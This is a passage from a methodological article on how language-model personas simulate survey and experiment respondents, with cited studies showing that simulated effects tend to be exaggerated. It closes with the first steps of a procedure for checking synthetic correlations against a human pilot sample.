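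Personas matter most for *interactions*, in which some kinds of people respond more than others. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 6 points among liberals and 2 points among conservatives. With equal numbers of both, the *main effect* (the average over everyone) is 4 points. A model could get the main effect right while predicting a rise of 8 points among liberals and none among conservatives.

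### Published experiments repeated with models

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, ran 154 published psychology experiments on GPT-4. Participants in these experiments read an invented scenario and report how they would react. The paper's final version, published in 2025, covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The three models, all now about two years old or older, reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions.

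Their effects were also two to three times as large as the original ones on the Fisher z scale, the atanh of the correlation used in the sample-size formula. An original correlation of 0.20 would become 0.38 to 0.54, and a researcher relying on the simulation would plan for about 25 to 50 people instead of 194. In the 2024 version, only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size. The simulated effects probably exceed the true effects by even more, because journals favour significant results and so published studies tend to overstate effects too.

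When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. That is close to their success rate for effects that the original studies did find, although success there also required an effect in the same direction. A significant result from such a simulation is therefore weak evidence that an effect exists. Some of the original studies may have missed real effects. If 80% of the tested effects were real and the studies had 80% power, 46% of the null results would be misses, and with 50% power, 68% would be. The original studies alone therefore can't show how many of the models' extra findings are false positives.

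In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li suggests that people's minds wander during an experiment, whereas repeated calls to a model reach essentially the same respondent. Simulated responses would therefore differ more between conditions and less within them. Both changes raise a standardised effect size, so we can't tell from the two- to threefold excess how much each contributes.

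The gap between main effects and interactions was even wider in marketing. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) repeated 45 studies from the *Journal of Marketing* with 19,447 Claude 3.5 Sonnet personas. It reproduced 76% of 111 main effects but only 27% of 22 interactions. Part of this gap may come from the original studies, because establishing an interaction takes a much larger sample than establishing a main effect, so some published interactions are probably chance findings.

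Whether a simulated interaction has the published direction can depend on a single sentence in the prompt. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) tested this with a health study in which trust and blood pressure jointly influenced how appealing people found a message. With one version of the prompt, five of six interaction coefficients had the published direction. Adding one sentence about the message's theme reduced this to none, while guessing would get three right on average. A third version, in which personas could enter states such as "medical skeptic", clearly reproduced the main effect of trust in a sample of 6,632, with average appeal rising from 2.41 among distrustful personas to 3.42 among trusting ones. However, only two of the six interactions had the published direction.

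A persona sentence can also change the main effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments, reports that one such sentence could erase, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the experiment. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, which suggests the model was recalling the textbook result.

### The right order but twice the size

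In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments, which had 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The model answered as a representative sample of Americans. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

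The team published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* reports that the correlations remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. In those cases, the model can't have been repeating results it had read. Prominent open-weight models also predicted the effects well.

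The predicted effects were nevertheless too large, at around twice the real size according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Each effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions. That difference doesn't depend on how widely the answers vary, so missing variation can't have doubled it. The treatment must have moved the model's answers more than it moved real people's.

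Inflating every effect by the same factor doesn't change the correlation between simulated and real effects, so a campaign that only wants the best message loses little by using the model. But a researcher who used the simulated effects to plan an experiment would recruit too few people. Detecting a true d of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 392 people per condition, but a researcher who expected the simulated d of 0.4 would recruit only about 98.

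The ranking was less accurate for the 606 effects in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome at once. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Interventions with the same aim probably differ less in strength than treatments from unrelated studies do, which makes them harder to rank.

### How much depends on the model

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared three models, including the much newer GPT-5.2, on one experiment. In the human study, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headline, while others also saw an AI-generated label such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". The models received each participant's political affiliation, some demographic facts and the same headline, with or without the label.

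The table gives partial eta-squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after the analysis has set aside the other factors. The last column shows how much higher respondents rated the accuracy of headlines from their own political side than of those from the other side, as a multiple of the human difference.

| | Effect of the label | Interaction with political affiliation | Preference for own side's headlines |
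|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | negligible | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | 0.011 | 0.00 |

Every model got the direction of the label's effect right. Cohen's d was about 0.11 for people and 0.90 for Llama, roughly eight times as large. Yet Llama's ratings didn't depend at all on whether a headline suited the persona's politics. A model can therefore greatly exaggerate a treatment's effect even if its ratings don't reflect the persona's politics where people's ratings would. Gemma, by contrast, understated the label's overall effect but exaggerated how much that effect depended on affiliation.

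GPT-5.2 came close to the human results throughout, but this is one experiment with a very small effect. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (November 2026) still finds that simulations often get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. Larger models seem to reproduce more findings. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tests 11 models on nine operations-management experiments, of which the smallest Qwen 2.5 model reproduced three and the largest reproduced seven. But the paper counts a finding as reproduced if the simulated effect passes a significance test, and an exaggerated effect passes more easily than an accurate one.

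Hoq and Weninger ran all three models at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Llama's effect may therefore be large because its ratings moved too far, varied too little or both.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, show how much missing variation can inflate effect sizes by itself. They gave four models the questions from 14 studies that many laboratories had repeated with people, and collected 1,000 answers for each set-up. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human project, including the original studies, exceeded 2.0. Raising the temperature increased the spread of the answers without otherwise changing their distribution much, and in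 most studies the effects shrank.

The models look better on null results in the same tests than in Cui and colleagues' replication. Five of the 14 findings had not replicated with human participants. In nine of the 15 combinations of model and temperature, none of these five that the researchers could analyse showed a significant effect in the original direction. However, five studies are very few, and the researchers also counted a sample as a failed replication when its answers hardly varied.

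### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Researchers who haven't yet run the human experiment can't check a simulated effect directly, so they usually check whether the synthetic answers resemble people's. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this approach on an experiment with 59,508 participants from 62 countries and 11 interventions meant to change climate attitudes and behaviour. Three small, inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) answered as each participant.

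On a 100-point scale, the synthetic answers differed from the real person's answer by 24 to 26 points on average. Two ordinary regressions trained on people's answers did only slightly better, at 23 to 24 points. But the AI models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4 points.

A model's error in estimating a treatment effect can differ from its error in predicting answers, because a treatment effect is the difference between two groups' answers. If a model overstates everyone's belief in climate change by 20 points, its answers are 20 points off but its treatment effect is correct. If it is accurate for the control group and 5 points too high for an equally large treatment group, its answers are off by 2.5 points on average, but its treatment effect is off by 5.

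Choosing a prompt by its realism made the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji used the control group to compare prompts, as a researcher without treatment data would have to. Showing the model examples of similar respondents produced the most realistic answers in all three models, but it also increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of pro-environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Prompting the model to reason from a person's values and beliefs to their behaviour reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but a researcher looking only at realism would not reliably have chosen that prompt. Across countries, the realism of the answers and the accuracy of the effects had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

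The largest errors were for pro-environmental action. Belief in climate change correlated with such action at only 0.11 among people, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. This resembles the excessive link between believing a rumour and sharing it, and suggests that the model predicts people's actions partly from their beliefs. However, the reasoning prompt raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effects overall, so a tight link doesn't always mean inaccurate effects.

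The model's predictions for action also changed oddly when the intervention's content changed. When Li and Ji rewrote a message about the scientific consensus to argue the opposite, the predicted effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as it should, but the predicted effect on action fell by only 1.3. Removing the message's persuasive content raised the predicted effect on action by 3.5 points.

### A treatment that changes the respondent

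A model given the same persona in two experimental conditions may simulate a different person in each. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. Their example is a test of two AI health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other speaks more generally. The prompt doesn't mention how fit the man is, so the model infers this from the conversation. It may answer as a serious athlete after the technical discussion, and may answer as someone less active after the general one.

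In a hypothetical example, 30% of real 30-year-old men are athletes, who are harder to please than other men. Athletes rate the general coach 4 and the technical coach 3.5, while other men rate them 6 and 5.5. Every man therefore prefers the general coach by half a point.

| | Athletes, general coach | Athletes, technical coach | Average rating, general coach | Average rating, technical coach | Apparent advantage of general coach |
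|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real experiment | 30% | 30% | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Simulation with drift | 20% | 70% | 5.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The apparent effect triples even though athletes and other men each react exactly as they should. The extra point is the 50-percentage-point difference in the share of athletes multiplied by the 2-point difference between athletes' ratings and other men's. If athletes were easier to please, the same drift would shrink the effect or reverse it.

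In a real experiment, random assignment keeps the share of athletes about equal in both groups. But a language model has learned from text in which people mostly end up in conversations that suit them, and athletes are more likely to have technical discussions about training. Assigning a simulated respondent to such a discussion therefore makes the model more likely to simulate an athlete. This is why Lin and colleagues compare a simulated experiment to an observational study, in which people choose their own treatment and the groups differ from the start. Gui and Toubia had earlier found signs of the same problem in simulated economic experiments.

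A *negative-control outcome* can reveal the drift. The researcher asks about something that the treatment can't affect but that depends on the kind of person answering. After the coaching session, for instance, the simulated man could say whether he competed in sport at school. One conversation can't change his past, so the answers should be the same in both conditions. Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance:

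> distance = ½ × sum of the absolute differences between the two conditions' shares, over all answers

If 70% say yes after the technical coach and 20% after the general one, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical. Samples differ a little by chance, so a small positive distance doesn't prove drift. There may also be drift when the distance is near zero, because the question may be unrelated to what has changed. For example, asking about the man's eye colour would not reveal the athletes.

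Lin and colleagues found drift in several major model families, both open and proprietary. They reduced it by adding the missing fact to the persona. In the example, the researcher would ask the simulated man about his fitness in both conditions, pick one of the answers at random and include it in the prompt for both coaches. Adding facts closely related to the treatment and the outcome substantially reduced the bias, but less relevant facts had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased it. The procedure also doesn't restore the real population, since drawing equally from both conditions would make 45% of the men athletes instead of 30%. This would matter if athletes and other men preferred different coaches.

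### When party loyalty is the effect

In some experiments, the persona's group identity is part of the cause under study. For example, researchers measure favouritism towards one's own party by having participants play games with a stranger whose party they vary. In the *dictator game*, the participant divides money with the stranger. In the *trust game*, the participant sends money, which is tripled, and hopes the stranger will return some. Favouritism is the extra amount a participant gives to someone from their own party, so it depends on both the persona's party and the treatment, which is the stranger's party.

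*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeated four such experiments with three models that had not been further trained as assistants. Each persona was either a life story or a demographic description in one of three formats. The figures below for simulated respondents are averages calculated from the published results.

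| Experiment | Participants | Favouritism among people | Demographic descriptions | Life stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | Democrats | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| | Republicans | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | Democrats | 2.46 | 1.99 | 2.60 |
| | Republicans | 2.33 | 1.57 | 2.13 |
| Trust game, published 2018 | Democrats | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| | Republicans | 1.22 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
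| Trust game, 2019 | Democrats | 2.11 | 1.74 | 1.93 |
| | Republicans | 1.76 | 0.90 | 1.56 |

When given demographic descriptions, the models usually showed less favouritism than people did, even though they strongly exaggerate party differences in surveys. Only 13 of the 72 separate results exceeded the human value. In the 2014 dictator game, simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in their favouritism, while real ones showed almost the same amount. The separate results also varied widely around the averages, ranging from 0.26 to 1.66 for simulated Democrats in that game.

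Moon and colleagues used two additions with every type of persona. *Temporal grounding* gives the year of the human study in a short question and answer before the game. *Consistency filtering* repeats the persona's identity during a long simulation and uses a second model to discard implausible replies. In a dictator game without either addition, one model's Republican personas gave an average of 4.01 to both Republicans and Democrats. With consistency filtering alone, they gave 4.13 to Republicans and 3.90 to Democrats.

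The year matters because favouritism in the human dictator games was nearly four times as large in 2019 as in 2014. Partisan hostility in the United States may have grown in that time, but the studies also differed in their instructions and participants. A simulated gap of 1.5 would be more than double the 2014 human figure but well below the 2019 one.

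## Why models overuse the persona: rationales, prompts and training

An effect size from a synthetic sample can be too large because personas move the answers too far, or because respondents with the same persona disagree too little. Researchers have proposed four causes. The model may give the typical answer for a profile rather than that of one person who fits it. The prompt may imply that every listed trait matters. The model's training text may describe groups mainly by what sets them apart. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may reduce the variety of its answers. Experiments on GPT-5-mini directly support the typical-answer explanation. The other three are plausible, but the evidence for them in simulated surveys is mostly indirect.

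### One typical answer for everyone who fits

In the invented example about the free week, the four people with an openness score of 4 answered 2, 5, 6 and 7. A simulator could reproduce this variety by picking one of the four answers at random for each persona with that score, or it could always give their average, 5. Always answering 5 predicts individual answers with less error on average, but it leaves the sample with no residual variation.

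Suchecki and Florès think a model given a persona behaves like a guesser, estimating what such a person would say by using the listed facts as cues. They borrow the idea from research on human judgement, where the psychologist Egon Brunswik described a judge who estimates something unseen from imperfect cues. Robyn Dawes later showed that a simple rule, applied the same way every time, is often more accurate than a person's overall impression.

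To test this, Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer the 15 European survey questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, with a separate call for every answer. If each call simulated a different plausible person, the three answers should differ about as much as those of real people with the same profile. Instead, all three were identical in 58% of cases. The variance between repeated answers was only 12% of the residual variance among people, so asking again doesn't restore the missing variety. The share ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty to the country's leaders.

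In another experiment, the researchers withheld the three facts in the persona that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. They either deleted those lines or replaced the values with "not recorded". For life satisfaction, the three facts were the person's health, their main activity and how they managed on their income. Both methods removed about half of the persona's influence on the answers, so the shorter prompt left by deletion can't be the main reason for the drop.

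These results allow a further check that isn't in the paper. If the model picked a random person who fits the description, withholding three facts would not change how much the answers vary overall. The variation those facts had explained would become extra disagreement among respondents with the same description. If the model instead gives the typical answer, that variation should disappear.

| | Explained by facts in the prompt | Residual | Total |
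|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.427 | 0.186 | 0.613 |
| Three facts deleted | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.428 |
| Three facts "not recorded" | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.420 |
| Expected after deletion if the model picked a random person | 0.230 | 0.383 | 0.613 |

(People's answers have a variance of 1. The residuals and the last row are calculated from the published averages.)

Deleting the facts reduced explained variance by about 0.20, but residual variation rose by only 0.01. The model's answers became more uniform, and the share of the most popular option rose from 45% to 55%. Nothing in the answers showed that information was missing.

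The typical-answer explanation accounts for the low residual variation in a model's answers, but not for the large differences between profiles. If a model returned exactly the average human answer for every profile, the persona would move its answers no further than it moves people's. In the European survey, the persona explained two to three times as much variance in the model's answers as in people's. The model's typical answers must therefore be wrong, with differences between profiles that are too large.

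### Facts that resemble the question

Suchecki and Florès used Shapley values to divide the explained variance among the 31 facts in each persona. A fact's Shapley value is how much adding it to a regression improves the prediction, averaged over many different orders of adding the facts. The table groups the results, again scaled so that people's answers have a variance of 1.

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
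|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Background and living situation | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

Most of the excess comes from the 21 personal values, which explain four to five times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's. The models rely especially on values worded like the question. When the question was whether people feel responsible for reducing climate change, "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of the variance the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's. Among people, country mattered more. When the question was about income differences, the value about equal treatment accounted for 67% in GPT-5-mini and 14% in people.

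The largest contribution from a single fact about the persona was on the question about teaching children obedience. How much the persona valued following rules accounted for variation in GPT-5-mini's answers equal to 0.82 of the total variation in people's answers.

The models' answers depended on several facts about the respondent, not just one. Measured by how evenly the influence was spread, people's answers depended on the equivalent of about six equally important facts, GPT-5-mini's on seven and Gemini's on eight. The facts influenced the models' answers more strongly than people's, and the ones with the most influence were often different.

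In an earlier version of the experiment that removed only the most influential fact, GPT-5-mini relied most on the runner-up instead on 13 of the 15 questions. When three facts were removed, the other 28 gained some influence, but this made up for only 14% to 19% of the loss. The persona lost about 90% of its influence on the life satisfaction question, but its influence grew by 11% to 26% on two questions about immigration, where openness to new experiences became the most influential fact.

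This is the best causal evidence in this area, because the researchers changed the prompt and measured how the answers changed. But it covers only GPT-5-mini, and although it shows which facts the model depends on, it doesn't show why the model came to weight them that way. Suchecki and Florès suggest that this dependence also makes simulated attitudes too consistent with each other. If answers about trust, immigration and inequality all depend on the same few values, they will vary together.

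### Does listing a trait make it seem relevant?

People usually mention a fact about someone only when it is relevant, so if a prompt describes a person as conservative and then asks about immigration, a model trained on human writing could treat the description as a hint about the answer.

Giorgi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors*, compared stating a persona's trait with only hinting at it. They gave GPT-4o 641 personas, each with a single trait, and had it judge whether five social media posts about race were offensive. Conservative personas flagged far fewer posts than liberal ones, with a Cohen's d of 4.58. Two bell-shaped distributions that far apart overlap by about 2%. Black and White personas differed with a d of 2.15 when race was stated, but there was no significant difference when race was implied by a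 name typical of one group. For gender, d fell from 0.87 when it was stated to 0.28 when it was implied by a name.

The contrast fits the idea that a stated trait works as a hint, but it also has simpler explanations. GPT-4o may not have linked the names firmly to a group. Much of the huge d for politics also comes from the design. About 186 personas had the same one-sentence description, which said they were conservative, so their answers could differ only through random variation between calls. When the spread within groups is that small, even a modest gap between the averages can produce a very large d.

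Listing a fact in a persona isn't enough to give it extra influence on the model's answers. Every persona in the European study began with the person's country, yet country explained less of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers than in people's. Choi and colleagues described each participant's contacts in detail, including who knew whom, but the synthetic answers barely depended on any of these details.

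The order of the facts could matter, since the European prompts listed the 21 values directly before the question. Choi and colleagues tested order by moving the information about contacts from the beginning of the profile to the end. Attitudes and habits still dominated the answers, so position probably doesn't explain their result, but nobody has run the same check on the European prompts.

In other studies, the persona had little effect on what models wrote. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) had models write claims that a person with a given profile might make. For half of the questions, the claims agreed with the survey question whatever the profile. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gave models distinct expert personas for security surveys, but the answers were often generic best practice. The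 simulated answers also changed little between survey years, while the human experts' answers did change.

A listed trait therefore seems to have too much influence mainly when the model already associates it with the question. To isolate the effect of listing, a researcher would have to keep the trait in the prompt and change only its prominence, for example by mentioning it in passing instead of at the top of a list.

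### Personality summaries

In their Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The models first condensed the 20 Big Five answers into a short character sketch instead of going through them one by one. One sketch described a person as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". The models then answered the new questionnaire based on the sketch.

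Liu and colleagues had four models read the reasoning and estimate how much each of the 20 answers had contributed, then compared these estimates with the weights in a regression trained on people's answers. The correlation was 0.98 when the contributions were added up by trait, but only 0.21 for individual questionnaire items. The trait correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only five traits and weights based purely on similarity of meaning reached 0.79. Still, the difference suggests that the models reason from a general label such as "neurotic" rather than from the particular answers behind it.

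The researchers then tested the sketches by changing what the models received. With only the sketch, the synthetic correlations still followed the human pattern but were too strong, as before. With both the sketch and the original 20 answers, all five models exaggerated the correlations more than they did with the answers alone. The models also predicted individuals somewhat better.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the sketch captures how traits combine, which the separate answers don't show. Another possibility is that a ready-made sketch makes the model interpret the 20 answers more consistently from call to call. As explained earlier, a more consistent model predicts people better but also exaggerates more.

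The experiment shows that adding a summary can strengthen the exaggeration. It had no comparison prompt that simply repeated the 20 answers in other words, so we can't tell whether condensing the persona caused the increase.

### The facts that models cite

Choi and colleagues collected about 42,600 pieces of reasoning from models deciding whether a persona would believe or share a false claim. Three of these models then listed the facts that supported each conclusion, and the researchers kept only the facts that all three named. On average, about four facts remained per conclusion, from profiles with roughly 16 kinds of information.

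Political leaning and trust in science came up most often. Social media use and health literacy were also common, while facts about the person's contacts were comparatively rare. The simulated answers overused or neglected largely the same facts in the regressions. The lists are approximate, since two people who checked 100 of the texts agreed with them only moderately.

It is somewhat reassuring that the facts the model cites match those that influence its answers, but a stated reason may not be the cause of an answer. Liu and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether written reasoning guides a model's answer or only justifies it afterwards. A strong association of misinformation with distrust of science could both lead the model to an answer and supply a convincing reason for it.

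Removing facts from the prompt would be a better test. If a model's stated reason for answering "likely to share" is that the person distrusts scientists, deleting that fact should change the answer more than deleting a fact the model didn't mention. The masking experiment on GPT-5-mini can't serve as this test because the researchers used regression to choose which facts to remove and didn't record the model's reasons.

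### Are the reasons one-sided?

People often see both sides of a question. Someone may want less immigration but worry about who will staff hospitals. If models produce only the reasons that fit the persona's stereotype, this could help explain their exaggerated answers. To test this, a researcher could ask people and their simulated counterparts for reasons, then count how many support the chosen answer and how many oppose it. No published study seems to have done this.

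The closest comparisons suggest that model-written reasons are more generic than one-sided. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), people and models explained their choices between designs. The models never said they disliked all the options or mentioned personal aversions, such as not wanting to share the information a design asked for. Many of their explanations read like impersonal guidelines, for instance a suggestion to make the text easier for non-native speakers.

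*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The model answers were broader, with the typical one covering four themes and the typical human answer only one. They were also much longer (31 words against 12), which leaves more room for extra themes. The model answers resembled each other more than the human answers did. About 30% of human answers asked for data to be deleted, compared with 11% of model answers.

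Some evidence suggests that models handle conflicting considerations badly. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, a persona's sex suggested one opinion and their education another, and the model failed to combine them into the expected answer. The paper argues that models miss small adjustments. For example, a person with a middling level of education might be only slightly less opposed to an idea than others of the same age.

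In the European data, however, a regression that added up the influence of each fact did nearly as well as one that allowed facts to interact, both for people and for the two models. When influences are added, facts that pull in opposite directions partly cancel out. So Gemini and GPT-5-mini seem to weigh conflicting facts against each other, even if they give some far too much weight.

### Does giving a reason first make the answer more extreme?

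A model predicts each word from the text before it, including text it has written itself. Once it has written that the person is a committed environmentalist, a moderate answer about climate change may become less likely. But a model can also exaggerate without writing out a rationale. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary chat versions of several models and versions that reason at length, and every version made the correlations too strong.

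Choi and colleagues had four chat models answer both directly and after writing out their reasoning, with mixed results. For GPT-4.1-mini, writing out the reasoning reduced the mismatch with people's answers on belief in health misinformation from 0.42 to 0.21, where 0 means identical distributions, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.28 on sharing political rumours. These figures measure overall fit, and a distribution can fit badly without being too extreme.

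The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. Li and Ji's prompt to reason from a person's values and beliefs to their behaviour made the link between belief in climate change and action much stronger, as one would expect when a prompt tells the model to derive one from the other. In Pew's test, by contrast, the amount of reasoning made little difference to how often synthetic respondents matched real ones. Neither study counted how often the answers fell at the ends of the scale, so it remains unclear whether a rationale makes individual choices more extreme.

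### How text describes groups

Writers tend to mention what is distinctive about a group. An article about conservatives and the environment is more likely to discuss their opposition to regulation than the many conservatives who recycle. A model trained on such text could learn to exaggerate the differences between groups. This would help explain why political views affected confidence in banks so much more in the models' answers than in people's. Political writing about banks is full of ideology, but most people's confidence in their bank has little to do with ideology.

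Choi and colleagues looked for such associations in the published training text of the OLMo family of models. They searched for phrases that combined a fact from the personas with "misinformation" or "disinformation" and found 187 relevant passages. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy often appeared in them, frequently with a clear direction, such as people with less trust being more likely to believe false claims.

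The search method favoured these topics. The researchers kept only passages that contained all the search terms, and the terms for personal networks included "age of alters" and "bond longevity", which few people use when writing about their friends. We also can't infer from OLMo's data what GPT or Grok learned. The researchers present the analysis as exploratory and claim no causal link. Testing for one would require training otherwise identical models on text with and without these associations and comparing their simulated answers.

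Models also overemphasise distinctive traits when they write the personas themselves. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with accounts written by people. The models emphasised racial markers and used too much culturally coded language. They described simplistic lives in elaborate sentences, often with a positive tone that masked this.

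Cheng, Piccardi and Yang proposed a measure of caricature in simulated text as early as 2023. They define a simulation as a caricature if a reader can easily tell it apart from the model's default text and it exaggerates the persona's characteristics at the expense of the topic. This work concerns how models write about people. A model that writes a stereotyped biography won't necessarily give stereotyped survey answers, although such a biography can distort the answers if a researcher uses it as a persona.

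In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated American presidential elections to measure what happens when a model writes more of the persona. The simplest personas contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. In the next versions, a model added objective details such as occupation, and then subjective ones such as political views and hobbies. In the most elaborate version, it wrote a free-form description.

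Personas that used only census facts gave the most realistic results. As the models wrote more of the persona, the simulated vote shifted left, and with free-form descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably read about those results, and also when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them.

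This shows that model-written detail can change the outcome of a simulated survey. But here the detail distorted the results in one direction and made the states more alike. We can't tell from this whether the same detail would widen the gap between, say, young and old voters within a state.

### Training for helpful answers

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This post-training rewards good answers, and a model can do well by giving the same good answer every time. But in a survey simulation, a hundred people with the same profile should give a range of answers.

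Suchecki and Florès cite several studies of this effect. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF substantially reduces the variety of a model's output compared with training on example answers alone. This is good evidence that post-training can reduce variety, but the study used general writing tasks. Jang and colleagues (2026) used public-opinion questions and found that, on more than half of the items, models trained to follow instructions gave the same answer every time the same persona and question were repeated.

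The most relevant comparison is by Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026), who tested base models against their post-trained versions on Pew survey data. The base models' answers were distributed more like people's and better preserved the differences between demographic groups. Moon and colleagues' simulation of partisan games is consistent with this. Their base models usually showed less favouritism than people did when the persona was a short demographic description. However, they did not compare these models with post-trained versions, so the lower favouritism may be due to the games themselves.

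Loss of variety can't be the only cause. It reduces residual variation, but it doesn't explain why values shift GPT-5-mini's answers so much more than they shift people's. It also can't explain Qwen's answers in the study by Bang and colleagues, which had more random variation than people's but were still too consistent across issues.

Post-training may also shift the answers of every persona in the same direction. In the European survey, both models overstated people's interest in politics and understated how much they value obedience. Suchecki and Florès note that this resembles the socially desirable answers other researchers have found in post-trained models, but they can't attribute it to post-training because they tested no base models. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* attributes the models' tendency to agree with the question, whatever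 the persona, to RLHF, but doesn't test this directly either.

Comparing the base and post-trained versions of one model on the same personas would help to separate the effects of the training text from those of post-training. If the base version already exaggerates the differences between profiles, the cause must be the text, the prompt or the way the model learned from them. If only the post-trained version exaggerates them, post-training is the cause. The comparison needs care because base models often follow a persona prompt less reliably, and a model that partly ignores the persona will also show smaller differences between groups.

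## How to detect inflated effects

Researchers can find out whether a model exaggerates, without knowing why, by comparing the right quantities in its answers and in human answers to the same questions. Most researchers first check whether the synthetic sample has the right averages or percentages, but that check can't reveal an inflated effect. Suppose 100 people with low openness scores and 100 with high scores say whether they would spend a free week in a place they have never seen.

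| Share choosing the new place | Low openness | High openness | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 45% | 55% | 50% | 10 points |
| Synthetic sample | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points |

The synthetic total is exactly right because the errors in the two groups cancel out. Because there are only two possible answers, the overall distribution is also right. But the correlation between openness and the choice is 0.10 among people and 0.60 in the synthetic sample. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, suggest that this can happen when a model learns a population's overall figures from published polls without learning how its groups differ.

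The six steps below apply to a study of how a trait relates to a preference. They use the earlier example, in which the correlation is 0.50 among synthetic respondents and 0.20 among human ones.

### Step 1: Collect a human pilot

The pilot participants fill in the same trait questionnaire and answer the same preference question as the synthetic respondents, in the same order, because order can change a human correlation considerably. Kutzner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their life in general and one specific part of it. The two ratings correlated at 0.32 when the general question came first and at 0.67 when it came second. A synthetic correlation of 0.67 could therefore be about twice the human correlation or equal to it, depending on the order in which the humans answered.

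The researcher should choose the model and the prompt before looking at the pilot answers. Otherwise they may pick a prompt that happens to suit the people in the pilot.

The size of the pilot depends on how large an excess the researcher wants to detect. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the formula resembles the earlier one for a single correlation:

> people needed = 3 + (2.80 / (atanh synthetic r − atanh human r))²

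| Synthetic r | True human r | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | about 70 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | about 165 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | about 690 |

For the first row, atanh 0.50 is 0.549 and atanh 0.20 is 0.203. Dividing 2.80 by the difference of 0.347 gives 8.1, whose square is about 65, and adding 3 gives 68 or 69 people. In the last row the difference is less than a third as large, so the pilot needs about ten times as many people. That is more than three times the 194 people needed for the study itself, so a researcher who suspects such a small excess should run the study instead of a pilot.

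The formula treats the synthetic correlation as known exactly, which is reasonable only if the synthetic sample is very large. With 1,000 synthetic respondents, distinguishing a correlation of 0.30 from one of 0.20 would take about 2,200 people.

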